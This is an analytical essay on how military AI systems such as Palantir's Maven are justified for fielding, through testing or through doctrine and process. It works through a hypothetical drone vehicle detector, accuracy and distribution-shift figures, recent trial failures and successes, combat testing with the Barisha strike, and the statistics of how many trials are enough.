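# Testing military AI systems compared with governing them by doctrine and process

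## Two ways to justify fielding a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search drone video for vehicles, recommend which unit should strike a target, guide weapons and help draft plans. Before troops receive such a system, somebody has to justify fielding it, and there are two broad ways to do so. One is measurement, in which testers run the system under stated conditions and compare what it did with what it should have done. The other is control by rule, in which officials set rules for how developers must build the system, who must review and approve it, and how troops may use it.

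Palantir, an American software company, builds one of the best-known of these systems, the Maven Smart System, for the US Department of Defense (DoD). The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a map-based screen that combines drone video, radar, satellite images and other intelligence. Computer-vision models find possible targets in the video and put a yellow box around each. A user can check the label, compare means of attack by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the strike from the same screen. Large language models let users question the data in ordinary language. Every US combatant command already uses the platform, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026 Deputy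 Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg directed that it become a program of record, meaning a formally approved program with its own place in the Pentagon's budget.

CSIS credits Maven with helping US forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, ten times what was possible before. The number of strikes measures speed, but not how often the yellow boxes were right.

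This section uses a hypothetical small drone whose camera feeds a vehicle detector, because Maven has too many parts, and too much of it is secret, to make a good worked example. Developers trained the detector on several hundred thousand aerial photographs in which people had marked the military vehicles. In flight, it draws a box around anything that looks like a military vehicle, gives the box a score, and passes high-scoring boxes to a targeting cell, the small staff that finds and checks targets for a commander. The detector doesn't fire weapons; an analyst accepts or rejects each box, and the commander decides whether to attack.

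### The vocabulary

*Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026), guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), defines test and evaluation (T&E) as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence about how systems behave and perform. In a test, for example, testers might park 40 trucks at known spots on a range, fly the drone over them and find that it detects 34. Evaluation is then judging that 34 is too few for what the targeting cell needs. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) separates both from the decision to field, which also takes into account operational need, cost and schedule, and which someone outside the test organisation usually makes. A general who badly needs the drone may therefore field it even though the evaluation found its performance inadequate.

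Developmental testing happens while engineers are still changing the design. The developer and the programme office do most of it, to find faults and check that the system meets its specifications. For the detector, it might mean running the model on photographs held back from training and discovering that it misses trucks in snow. The US Code defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" to determine whether equipment is effective and suitable for "typical military users", together with the evaluation of the results. Having a tired intelligence section use the drone for a week against an opposing force that hides its vehicles under nets is closer to that definition than testing the model on photographs.

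Verification means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what its users need. A detector that finds a truck from 2,000 metres in daylight, as its contract requires, passes verification, but it may still fail validation if the targeting cell using it works mostly at dusk. For learned systems, both checks also apply to the training data. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) defines verifying these data as establishing that they are good enough to train a credible model, and validating them as establishing that they suit the intended use and environment. A hundred thousand flawless photographs of desert would pass verification but fail validation for a system meant for Finland.

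Process-based governance controls a system by requiring principles, documents, reviews, approvals and named responsible officials. For example, a rule might bar any unit from receiving the detector until a lawyer has reviewed it and a named official has signed for the remaining risk. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) describes such measures as "deliberate frictions" that affect safety indirectly, through discipline and accountability.

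Doctrine is a force's authoritative guidance on how to fight. Here the term also covers targeting procedures, rules of engagement and rules on human judgment. Doctrine might forbid attacking a vehicle solely because the detector has drawn a box around it, and require the analyst to confirm the vehicle from a second source. Process mostly applies before the unit receives the drone, while doctrine mostly applies once the drone is in the air.

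### The gun that met most of its specifications

Even before military AI, a weapon could meet its specification without working in combat. In the late 1970s the US Army set out to build the Sergeant York, a radar-directed, computer-controlled anti-aircraft gun to protect forward troops from helicopters and low-flying aircraft. To get the gun in about six and a half years, the Army scheduled less testing than usual before production and relied on components that already worked elsewhere.

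The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described early signs of trouble in 1984 testimony. GAO said that a check test begun in November 1981 had shown that faults known since the contractor was chosen were still present. A seven-month reliability test did not take place because the prototype was not fit for Army testers to use. The Army still bought guns, under fixed-price options tied to calendar dates rather than demonstrated performance.

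GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) reports the results of the decisive tests, held in 1985. In the developmental test, the gun met or exceeded 141 of the 163 specifications tested. Army evaluators considered seven of the 22 failures particularly significant, including shortfalls in detecting targets. The operational test that followed was the first attempt to try the gun in a realistic battlefield setting, and two sets of evaluators disagreed about the results. The Army concluded that the gun had performed significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The Pentagon's new Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) concluded that it was only marginally better than other available air defences, ineffective at its mission, and too often out of service to be suitable for combat. They disagreed partly because the Army compared the gun with its predecessor, while DOT&E also judged whether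 it could stop helicopters.

Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger accepted the DOT&E evaluation and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 of a planned 614 guns. By then the programme had cost $1.8 billion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Research, Testing, Production Phases Overlap* (1985). Like the developmental test, the manufacturer's warranty covered performance against the contract's specifications under controlled conditions, but not the effects of weather, terrain or enemy countermeasures.

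Weinberger did not concede that buying before testing was finished had been a mistake. He said that completing all the tests first was "a luxury of time" that the country did not have against Soviet helicopters. The record gives that defence a little support. GAO found that the gun would have entered service about ten years after the programme began, well behind its own plan but faster than the twelve-year average for seven comparable Army systems. GAO wanted the Army to keep looking for faster methods, provided that testing exposed major shortcomings before production started.

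Congress had created DOT&E by a law of 24 September 1983, against Pentagon resistance. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* (2025), from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, names the Sergeant York and the M16 rifle, which jammed in combat, among the failures that led to the office. The order of events matters a little here. The gun's early troubles preceded the law, but the verdict that ended the programme came from the office the law had set up. The director reports on whether operational tests were adequate and whether a weapon proved effective and suitable, and full production must wait for that report. It need not wait for a favourable one. As POGO points out, a defence secretary may proceed despite serious deficiencies, as happened with the F-35 fighter. (The office itself lost more than half its staff in cuts in May 2025.)

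Operational testing has never perfectly reproduced war, either. A month before the Sergeant York gun was cancelled, DOT&E's first director, John Krings, suggested that its tests did not fairly represent the Soviet threat, according to the Los Angeles Times. After the cancellation, Time quoted his judgment that the gun, "as tested", was not operationally effective. Limiting a finding to the test conditions in this way is a useful habit.

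Rules specific to autonomy and AI came decades later. In November 2012 DoD issued Directive 3000.09, its first policy on autonomous weapons, which required senior officials to review some of them. In February 2020 it adopted five ethical principles, which require its AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

### Behaviour that nobody wrote

Suppose engineers had built the vehicle detector from written rules, such as checks for wheels, a flat bed and a certain length. A reviewer could read the rules and foresee some of the detector's mistakes. The Department of Defense guidebook treats this kind of AI as "just software", hard to test in the same ways as other software.

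To build a learned detector, by contrast, developers show a model a photograph, compare the boxes it draws with the ones people drew, and let a training procedure adjust the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that its next attempt is slightly closer. They repeat this many times. A computer-vision model may have hundreds of millions of parameters, and according to the guidebook, they generally have no straightforward meaning in terms of the problem. Someone can read all the code that runs the model and still not know whether it will draw a box around a particular truck under a particular tree.

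So testers have to watch what the model does, but they can't count on it to behave as smoothly as older equipment. An aircraft has a performance envelope of altitudes, speeds and weather within which its behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and physics can predict the exceptions, such as near the speed of sound. With many learned models, a very small change in the input can produce a sharply different output, and according to the guidebook, no known theory predicts where this will happen in most cases. The detector could therefore fail anywhere inside its envelope, even between two conditions in which it did well.

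More training data helps, but it cannot cover every condition a fielded system will meet. In the National Academies' *Definitions and Perspectives* (2023), a committee that advised the US Air Force explained that real conditions keep changing, rare events leave few examples, and data on situations that have not happened yet can only come from simulation. In the companion chapter, *Test and Evaluation of DAF AI-Enabled Systems* (2023), the committee said that fielded models are certain to meet conditions absent from their training data and behave in unanticipated ways. It also concluded that the old sequence for aircraft, with developmental testing followed by operational testing and then fielding, fails for AI because models need retraining and retesting for as long as they are in use.

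Even a careful audit of the development process does not settle how the finished detector will behave, so it cannot make up for what tests miss. Auditors can check where the photographs came from, who labelled them, whether the developers kept test images apart from training images, and who approved the release. But the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which governs operational testing of AI-enabled systems, tells testers to allow for the possibility that repeated training on the same inputs yields different models. Two detectors with the same accurate paperwork could therefore classify the same truck differently. The guidebook says that process evidence "might have a role" in assuring some stakeholders, depending on the programme and the developer's history. That seems about right, though it undersells the use of audits in planning tests. If an audit finds no winter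 photographs in the training set, testers know to try the detector in snow, although the audit cannot show how it will perform there.

The procedures are incomplete for newer kinds of AI. As issued in December 2024, the Department of Defense manual excludes generative AI, such as large language models, until test methods mature, although Maven already includes generative AI.

### Four questions about the detector

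A commander offered the drone would want to know whether it works, whether it is lawful, who is accountable for it, and whether it will still work next month.

Testing is the natural way to find out whether a system works, but any claim that it works always needs to specify the place, season, user and opponent. The 34 boxed trucks, for example, were parked on one range on one day.

Whether an attack that uses an AI target detector is lawful depends partly on the detector and partly on what people do with it. The law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish military objects from civilian ones. In *The Practical Role of 'Test and Evaluation' in Military AI*, Callahan (2025) argues that testing is the practical way to show that a system can be used within that law. Callahan works for Scale AI, which develops evaluations of AI models. He would replace the broad question of whether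 AI can be trustworthy with the narrower one of whether a particular system, in a particular context, does its task consistently with legal obligations. One of his examples is a convoy of identical-looking pickup trucks of a kind that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. He would have testers run the system through thousands of similarly ambiguous scenes.

The proposal is sensible, but the pickup trucks are a harder case than Callahan acknowledges. If they look the same from the air, their legal status depends on who is using them and for what, which no number of test images can show. Testing can measure how often the detector draws a box around such trucks anyway, but someone still has to write the rule for what the analyst does next.

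A test score cannot settle who is accountable for the detector. The Department of Defense guidebook states that accountability for how a force employs AI is not a testing function, although test findings can help leaders choose well. If the cell attacks a farmer's lorry, investigators will look for the official who approved the detector, the analyst who accepted the box and the commander who gave the order, and they can identify them only through process and doctrine.

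Both testing and process have a hard time justifying a detector's use next month, when leaves may have fallen, the enemy may have changed its camouflage, or the developer may have sent an update. The Department of Defense manual requires a monitoring plan that identifies changes which may call for more testing. This requirement makes new evidence more likely, but it is not itself evidence of how the detector will perform under the new conditions.

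In practice the two approaches overlap. The same manual requires programmes' test strategies to demonstrate alignment with the ethical principles. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) examines the rules for buying software through the case of an imagined targeting AI, and finds that they explicitly require test planning, while separate guidance supplies most of what is specific to AI. Rules can also make a test credible. The manual forbids testers to share the independent test data with the system's developers. Without that rule, a high score might mean only that the developers had already seen the test data.

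When the two kinds of evidence are mixed, it is easy to mistake one for the other. Richard and colleagues reviewed 240 documented testing practices with a focus on AI agents, which are systems that use tools and memory to pursue a goal over many steps. They concluded that test results may satisfy process requirements without justifying the inference that a system will behave in the field as it did in testing. The vehicle detector is much simpler, but the same mistake is possible with it. The signature on its test report is evidence that somebody tested it and accepted the result, and the figures in the report are evidence that it found 34 of 40 parked trucks on that range. A claim that it can find moving trucks under nets in another valley needs further argument. Comparing testing with doctrine and process means asking which of these claims each piece of evidence supports.

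## From laboratory scores to trials in realistic conditions

The flight in which the detector found 34 of 40 parked trucks would come somewhere in the middle of a test programme. Before it, testers would have run the model on stored photographs. After it, they should give the drone to an ordinary unit and have somebody try to hide from it. The testing frameworks of the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office divide this work into tests of the AI model, the integrated system, the system with its users, and the whole in operations. The Department of Defense manual on operational testing covers the same kinds of test and makes that office responsible for issuing methods and guidance.

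The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) cautioned that technical measures of a component or system may not correlate directly with performance in operations. Relying on early scores is still tempting because each step of testing usually costs more than the one before and allows fewer repetitions. A computer can score 100,000 photographs in an afternoon, while a unit might get one week a year on a large exercise.

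### Scoring the model

The first score comes from photographs that were not used in training. To keep them separate, the manual divides the data into four collections. Developers train the model on one and use another, drawn from the same population, to check its learning and choose settings. They share a third, a test set, with the testers, so that both measure the finished model in the same way. The developers never receive the fourth, the independent test set. It can't share any images with the others, it has to represent planned operations, and it should mix familiar and unfamiliar scenes and allow for some faulty inputs.

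Suppose the independent set for the vehicle detector holds 1,000 photographs, half with one truck and half with none. People have drawn a box around each truck, and these boxes are the ground truth, the independently known correct answers. Testers accept a box from the model if it overlaps the human one enough. A common rule requires the area the two boxes share to be at least half the total area they cover.

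The detector finds 450 of the 500 trucks and draws a false box on 30 of the 500 empty scenes. Its recall, the share of trucks it finds, is 450/500, or 90%. Its precision, the share of its boxes that contain a truck, is 450/480, or about 94%. Its accuracy, which the manual defines as the percentage of correct predictions "over a specific dataset", is 920/1,000, or 92%.

The last words of that definition matter because most frames on a surveillance flight are empty. Suppose the drone sends back 10,000 frames, 50 of which contain a truck, and the model performs exactly as it did in the laboratory. It finds 45 trucks, but it also draws false boxes on 6% of the 9,950 empty frames, which makes 597. Precision has dropped from 94% to 7%, and the analyst has to throw out about 13 boxes for every good one. Yet accuracy has risen slightly to 94%, and a detector that never drew a box would score 99.5%.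 A vendor's accuracy figure therefore means little until the buyer knows how often real targets appeared in the test set.

The labels used to score a model can also be wrong. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a history of Project Maven in 2026, told The Wire China that the Maven team first used volunteers from the armed services to label its images. The volunteers labelled inconsistently, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on the images. Labelling is still a problem, she said, even though the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency now has a $700 million contract solely for that work. Testers can find mistakes like these by having a second person label the same images. A truck hidden so well that every labeller missed it is harder to catch, because it has no label and the model isn't penalised for missing it too.

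### The drone and its users

A model that does well on a laboratory computer still has to run on the aircraft, where it faces problems that stored photographs don't reveal. Engineers may need to compress it to fit a small processor, and the manual tells testers to consider how that affects its performance. The camera shakes and the video link drops frames. The navigation system also has its own error, so the model can correctly draw a box around a truck while the targeting cell receives coordinates for the barn next door.

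At this stage, testers can get the ground truth from satellite-navigation trackers on the trucks. They can fly the drone and compare its reports with the trackers' logs. They now score the whole chain, including whether a report arrived, how late it was and how many metres off its position was.

Maven's algorithms ran into trouble when the military tried to adapt models for finding things like tanks in satellite imagery to run on drones. In the podcast episode *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson said that automatic target recognition had not been successful on these drones. She blamed the difficulty of fitting AI to many different platforms, algorithms that arrived late, bureaucratic infighting, and companies that preferred their own software. She also told The Wire China that some vessels have only one camera, and a single drop of spray on the lens can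 interfere with tracking. Someone has to test the boat in a swell to learn that it needs more lenses.

Once an analyst joins the test, testers should measure the analyst's decisions. They still know where the trucks are, but they also record which boxes the analyst accepted, how long each one took, and whether the analyst noticed when the drone flew into conditions it could not handle. The manual explicitly covers the last of these: testers should evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including after it leaves its expected performance envelope. A detector that draws 13 false boxes for every truck might suit an analyst with a free hour but be useless to one watching four screens.

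Systems that recommend actions are harder to score than systems that identify objects, because a battle plan has no known correct answer. US Central Command therefore compared AI recommendation engines with people when it experimented with them in late 2023. Its chief technology officer, Schuyler Moore, said the engines "frequently fell short" of humans in proposing orders of attack, according to Quartz's *The Pentagon is upping its bet on AI*. Models have improved enormously since then, so that result is mostly of historical interest, but the choice of benchmark still matters.

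In July 2026 Army researchers brought a planning tool called COA-GPT to Project Convergence, the Army's largest experiment, at Fort Irwin in California. They designed it to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The Army can measure the tool's speed with a stopwatch, but to judge the plans' quality it would need something like a panel of experienced officers who grade plans without knowing who or what wrote them, or an opponent who fights against the plans.

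### An opponent who wants the test to fail

In an operational trial, a typical unit gets the drone and a mission, such as finding a convoy before it reaches a bridge. The evaluators care more about whether the targeting cell found the convoy in time to act than about how accurately the software drew boxes around vehicles.

A trial of this kind has to establish how often a system works, including in poor conditions, which a single demonstration can't do. In 2020 American soldiers fired a rocket at a tank on a training range in North Carolina and destroyed it, the first time the Army had struck a target that an AI program had located and identified. OODA Loop (2024) quotes the colonel in charge of the effort, Joseph O'Callaghan, as saying that the shot "showed us the art of the possible". That seems fair, since one hit establishes only that the chain from camera to rocket can work. The 18th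 Airborne Corps went on to develop the Maven Smart System through exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes.

A trial becomes realistic mostly by including the conditions that make detection hard. Fog, low sun, snow and the ground behind a truck all change how it looks. Camouflage nets lower recall because the detector misses real trucks, and decoys lower precision because it boxes inflatable ones. Testers also need to combine these conditions, since a detector that works on snow and nets separately may still fail on a snow-covered net. The manual recommends combinatorial testing, which tests the interactions between conditions systematically.

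Jamming is especially important to test because it is one of the main reasons militaries buy autonomous weapons. In Nextgov's *The Pentagon is already testing tomorrow's AI-powered swarm drones, ships* (2024), Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official responsible for emerging capabilities, explained that jammers can cut the link between a drone and its operator, so militaries are building drones that can finish a mission without that link. A trial with a perfect radio link therefore leaves out the situation these drones are built for. Autonomous systems may still perform poorly under jamming. Newsmax's *New Unit to Speed Pentagon's AI Weapons Effort* (2025), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, describes a Pentagon analysis of systems from Replicator, a programme begun in 2023 to field thousands of autonomous drones and boats. The analysis found that many would be vulnerable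 if an enemy jammed satellite navigation and communications. Even a slow network can do harm, since the correct position of a moving truck is useless if it arrives ten minutes late.

The hardest condition to reproduce is an opponent who learns. An opposing force that follows a script will use the same tricks against the drone all week, but soldiers who are free to experiment may notice within days that the detector ignores trucks parked against walls, and then park every truck there. The manual also requires attacks on the AI itself during live fire testing, which measures how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does. These attacks include data poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers use to build or test the model; evasion, which deceives the finished model; and interrogation, which queries a system to learn about it.

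One big advantage of a well-run exercise over war is that the opposing force can afterwards tell the evaluators where every vehicle was, including those that the drone flew over but failed to detect.

### Simulation and missing enemies

The manual has testers supplement live data with simulation for conditions that are too rare or too dangerous to fly in. Before a simulation can be used, testers must verify it and then validate it by comparing it with the real world, and an official must then accredit it, which means formally accepting it for a particular use.

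Testers can validate a simulation by rebuilding the real flight over the 40 trucks in software, with the same positions, light, altitude and camera, and running the detector on the artificial video. If it finds 39 trucks there but found 34 in the real video, the artificial scenes are too easy, perhaps because they have no dust or motion blur. Even if it finds 34 in both, the testers should check whether it missed the same six trucks, because the totals can match by accident.

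If the misses match as well, the testers have some reason to trust the simulation for similar cases, such as the same trucks an hour later. They have much less reason to trust it for snow until they have flown the drone in snow. Simulation is most useful for conditions that fall between those tested in live flights, or for events that no range officer would allow, such as a drone losing its link over a town.

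Enemy equipment is a problem at every stage, because the US military cannot bring a Chinese destroyer to a test range. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, reports that a single algorithm needs roughly 10,000 accurately labelled images. In 2023 the military began a large effort to collect imagery of Chinese vessels. By the summer of 2025 it could show General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, an algorithm that recognised a Chinese destroyer. Manson said in her conversation with Bateman that the algorithm succeeded only some of the time, and she told The Wire China that accuracy was still not where anyone would want it.

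When images of the destroyer are that scarce, each one that testers hold back for the independent test set is a real loss to the developers, who can't train on it. Modellers are likely to build the simulated destroyer from the same pictures, so a good score in the simulator adds less evidence than it seems to. In a live trial, a friendly ship has to stand in for the Chinese one. The pictures also date from peacetime, so they don't show damage or any disguise that the Chinese navy is saving for a war.

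### Maven outside the desert

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Some of the largest publicly reported examples in any military system come from Maven, whose developers trained its early algorithms mostly on drone video from the Middle East and neighbouring regions. According to *Point, click, destroy*, models that succeeded 70% of the time in Afghanistan succeeded 30% of the time in the Philippines, where people moved in front of green jungle rather than dusty yellow ground.

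The algorithms had even more trouble in Ukraine after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, where they struggled with snow and with tanks. They could not distinguish intact tanks from ones with their turrets blown off, which made them useless for assessing damage. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. American officers gathered more satellite images, including pictures of the Russian tanks lined up on the route to Kyiv, and had Microsoft, Amazon and other suppliers retrain the models. The scores began to recover, but not immediately, and delays are most harmful in the opening days of a war.

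In tests that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, while analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps managed 84%. Such comparisons are uncommon. Manson found that the Maven team had trouble judging its algorithms because it had no baseline for human performance. The team also objected that comparing algorithms with people was unfair, since an algorithm can search far more territory than any analyst and pass what it finds to a person for checking.

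The objection has some force, because an analyst who can identify 84% of the tanks in a valley finds none of them without time to look there. But it holds only if there are few enough false alarms for people to check, and a percentage of objects correctly identified does not count false alarms. Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander, gave Maven a "C" at a 2024 conference covered by AFCEA, and said that officials would welcome any system that did better.

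These percentages are old and describe computer-vision models that the military has since retrained, but they still show how far a score can fall when the scenery changes. Nobody had tampered with the algorithms between Afghanistan and the Philippines. The developers could have discovered the drop beforehand by testing the models on a few days of labeled Philippine video.

### Failed and successful trials since 2025

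The best-known recent failures involve Anduril Industries, an American company that builds drones and the software that runs them. TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarises a November 2025 Wall Street Journal investigation of the company's tests. More than a dozen drone boats failed during a Navy exercise off California in May 2025, and sailors warned of safety violations and potential loss of life. That summer, a mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, the company's uncrewed jet fighter, during a ground test. In August, a test of its Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon.

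Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* describes additional failures in the air. One Altius drone fell 2.4 kilometres out of control over Eglin, an Air Force base in Florida, and another spiralled down and crashed. A Ghost X uncrewed helicopter came down during Army training in Germany in January 2025.

Anduril responded that the failures were part of development, and that a company that tests a great deal also breaks a great deal. The headline of The Wall Street Journal's investigation, *'We Do Fail … a Lot'* (2025), makes much the same point. Anduril's argument is a reasonable defence of developmental testing, whose purpose is to find faults, and a fire in Oregon is much better than one on a warship. But the defence is strongest when the company fixes the fault and then passes the same test, and weaker for equipment that troops already have.

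These failures may not have much to do with AI. A damaged engine is not evidence of how well a target-recognition model works. The boats are a better example of why laboratory scores are not enough, since a model with perfect recall is no help on a boat that has stopped responding.

Other companies had similar trouble. In a Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled and another hit it, according to the Reuters report *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (Dawn, 2025). Newsmax reports that software often failed to identify targets or coordinate fleets of vehicles in field exercises for the Replicator programme. Manson told Bateman about a test in which an autonomous boat under tow accidentally switched into autonomous mode, turned, and capsized the towing boat, leaving its captain in the water. The testers stopped and wrote new safety procedures.

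Many trials have gone well, including some of Anduril's. In September 2025 the Defense Department announced successful test flights of drone interceptors from Anduril and Zone 5 Technologies, and gave both companies more money to refine them (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon awards more funding to refine drone interceptor technology for Navy*, 2025). A month later Anduril won an Army competition for counter-drone fire control, the software that helps soldiers track drones and aim at them. The Army's product manager said the competition took place in a realistic operational environment (Ames, *Army, DIU Select Anduril to Advance Next-Generation Counter-UAS Fire Control Capabilities*, 2025).

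In November 2026, Near Earth Autonomy flew a Black Hawk helicopter autonomously in Tennessee under a remote operator's supervision. The helicopter avoided obstacles in flight and on landing, followed the terrain at 300 feet and accepted a new task in mid-air. This account comes from the company's own press release, which Soldier Systems reprinted as *Near Earth Autonomy Demonstrates Hazard Avoidance and Adaptive Mission Execution* (2026).

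These stories are a poor basis for estimating a success rate, because failures tend to reach the public through journalists and successes through press releases, and neither usually comes with the number of attempts. An exception is a counter-drone laser that the Navy tested from an aircraft carrier in October 2025. Its maker, AV, told Janes that it hit all 17 of its targets (Roaten, *US Navy tests containerised directed energy weapon*), but it is unclear what AI contributed to that result, if anything. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute in New York, has complained that the public lacks even the most basic information about which AI systems the Pentagon is adopting and how safe and effective they are.

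### Combat as a test

In a speech on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would test autonomous weapons in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat to decide which systems to expand quickly, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). He also set up Project Agincourt, which is to prepare a new Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027.

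Owen West, the director of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL senior chief, lead the project. They set out their approach in a letter of 19 October, which MeriTalk quotes: "Competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale, and which are cut." They added that new systems would not be "declared ready on paper". The Ritz Herald's *Project Agincourt Outlines Path for New Autonomous Warfare Command and Industry Role* quotes another line from the same announcement: "Urgency does not excuse imprecision."

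Testing in combat exposes systems to the conditions that a test range has to imitate, including jamming and an enemy with a strong motive to adapt. It also keeps results current. Hegseth's example is Ukraine, where both sides keep changing their equipment and countermeasures, so even a careful trial may soon be out of date. He argued that the United States must develop, test and modify autonomous systems as fast as the fighting changes.

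Ukrainian troops have used combat as a test. TechCrunch reported that front-line soldiers of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, stopped using Anduril's Altius drones in 2024 after finding that they crashed and failed to hit targets. The soldiers would probably have learned little from another year of trials in Florida.

Maven's problems in the snow are probably the best example in favour of realistic trials. The war exposed a weakness that earlier testing had not dealt with, and the developers began fixing it. They also had unusually good ground truth, because a long column of tanks on a known road is easier to confirm by satellite than most targets are.

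Even the Altius evidence is less clear than it first appears. Britain's defence ministry, which agreed in March 2025 to pay £30 million for more of the drones for Ukraine's navy, said the navy had "expressed their satisfaction" with them. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukraine's armed forces declined to comment, citing state secrets. The SBU unit's account and the navy's could both be true, since a unit on land and a navy over the Black Sea face different jamming and different targets. Evaluators on a test range could fly the drone under both sets of conditions and compare the results, but outsiders have only two second-hand opinions and no flight records.

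Even the force doing the fighting often has poor ground truth in combat. Maven was first used in combat in December 2017, on video from ScanEagle drones. A week into what Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* calls "combat trials", the algorithm was identifying people, vehicles and buildings with about 80% accuracy. Analysts can calculate such a figure by checking the algorithm's labels against the same video, which will catch a goat labelled as a person but won't reveal who a person was.

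A 2019 strike in Syria illustrates the difference. During the American raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in the village of Barisha, a farm worker named Barakat was riding home with two friends. Maven detected their vehicle, which the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The attack killed his friends, and Barakat lost his right arm. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) combines Manson's discovery of Maven's role with the account Barakat gave to NPR. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

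The detector was right by the standards of a laboratory test, since it reported a vehicle and one was there. The strike might even count as a success in a record of Maven's combat performance compiled from official findings.

Misses are harder still to count. On the range, testers know that the detector overlooked six trucks because they parked the trucks themselves. In war, troops investigate what they attack and rarely learn what the detector missed. Combat can therefore give a rough estimate of precision, if somebody checks the strikes, but almost no information on recall. The manual already tells testers to document unexpected outcomes in the operational environment, but they can't document a vehicle that nobody noticed. A force could improve on this by saving a random sample of the video in which the detector drew nothing and having analysts search it later, which would at least catch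 the vehicles that people can see.

Combat testing also involves people on the ground who have not agreed to take part in a trial. A supporter can reply that the war would go on without the test, and that troops with older equipment might kill more civilians. That is a serious answer when the commander would have ordered the attack anyway, but it does not cover an attack like the one at Barisha, where the software flagged a vehicle that the people watching had overlooked.

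Combat data should be able to show whether AI has reduced harm overall. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, examined Somalia, where the US military also introduced Maven in December 2017. American strikes and civilian deaths both increased afterwards. That does not show that Maven caused the increase because, as Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* points out, policy changes also contributed. Shabibi's narrower conclusion, that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, is better supported. A stronger conclusion would require comparing strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but the number that used it is classified.

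## How many trials are enough

The detector found 34 of the 40 trucks on the test range, which suggests that it finds 85% of trucks. But 40 trucks is a small sample, and a standard calculation puts the true rate anywhere between about 70% and 94%. This test and all the other figures for the detector are invented. The interval from 70% to 94% is a 95% confidence interval. If testers repeated the test many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. A targeting cell might accept a detector that finds 94% of trucks and reject one that finds 70%, so it needs more trials, and the number depends on how rare failures have to be.

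### A test without a failure

Suppose the developers improve the model, and in the next test it finds every truck. It still has some true miss rate, p, which nobody knows. The chance that it finds one truck is 1 − p, and if the trials are independent, the chance that it finds n trucks in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers can work out how high p could be before a clean run becomes implausible. By convention they draw the line where the clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

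(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). Since ln(0.05) is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is about 3/n. By the exact formula, it takes 299 clean trials to show a miss rate below 1%, and 2,995 to show one below 0.1%. Forty clean trials show only that the rate is below about 7%. The 3 is roughly the number of misses to expect if the true miss rate were at the upper limit. A detector that misses 1% of trucks would miss about three in 299 trials on average, so missing none would be surprising.

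*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND study of self-driving cars by Kalra and Paddock, uses the same formula. Kalra and Paddock note that the required confidence varies by field, and that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% when it tests components. At 50% confidence, the detector would need only 69 trials without a miss to show a miss rate below 1%. A buyer who is told that a system "demonstrated" 99% reliability therefore also needs to know the confidence level.

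Good detectors often fail the clean-run test. One with a true miss rate of 0.5%, half the allowed rate, would get through 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. If testers allow one miss, they need 473 trials to support the same claim. If developers retrain the model to fix whatever caused the miss, testers must, strictly speaking, restart the count, because the new model may have new faults.

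### Three hundred images from thirty flights

The 3/n rule applies to independent trials, but images from the same flight have the same haze, altitude and background. If the detector misses one truck because of the haze, it will probably miss the next one too.

Suppose testers fly 30 times and keep ten images from each flight, with one truck in each image. Statisticians measure how alike the results within a flight are with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one result gives no information about the others and 1 if all ten images succeed or fail together. They divide the number of images by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of images per flight, to get the equivalent number of independent trials. With a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so the 300 images are equivalent to about 55 independent trials. If the detector finds every truck, the upper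 limit on its miss rate is a little over 5%, instead of the 1% it would be with 300 independent trials.

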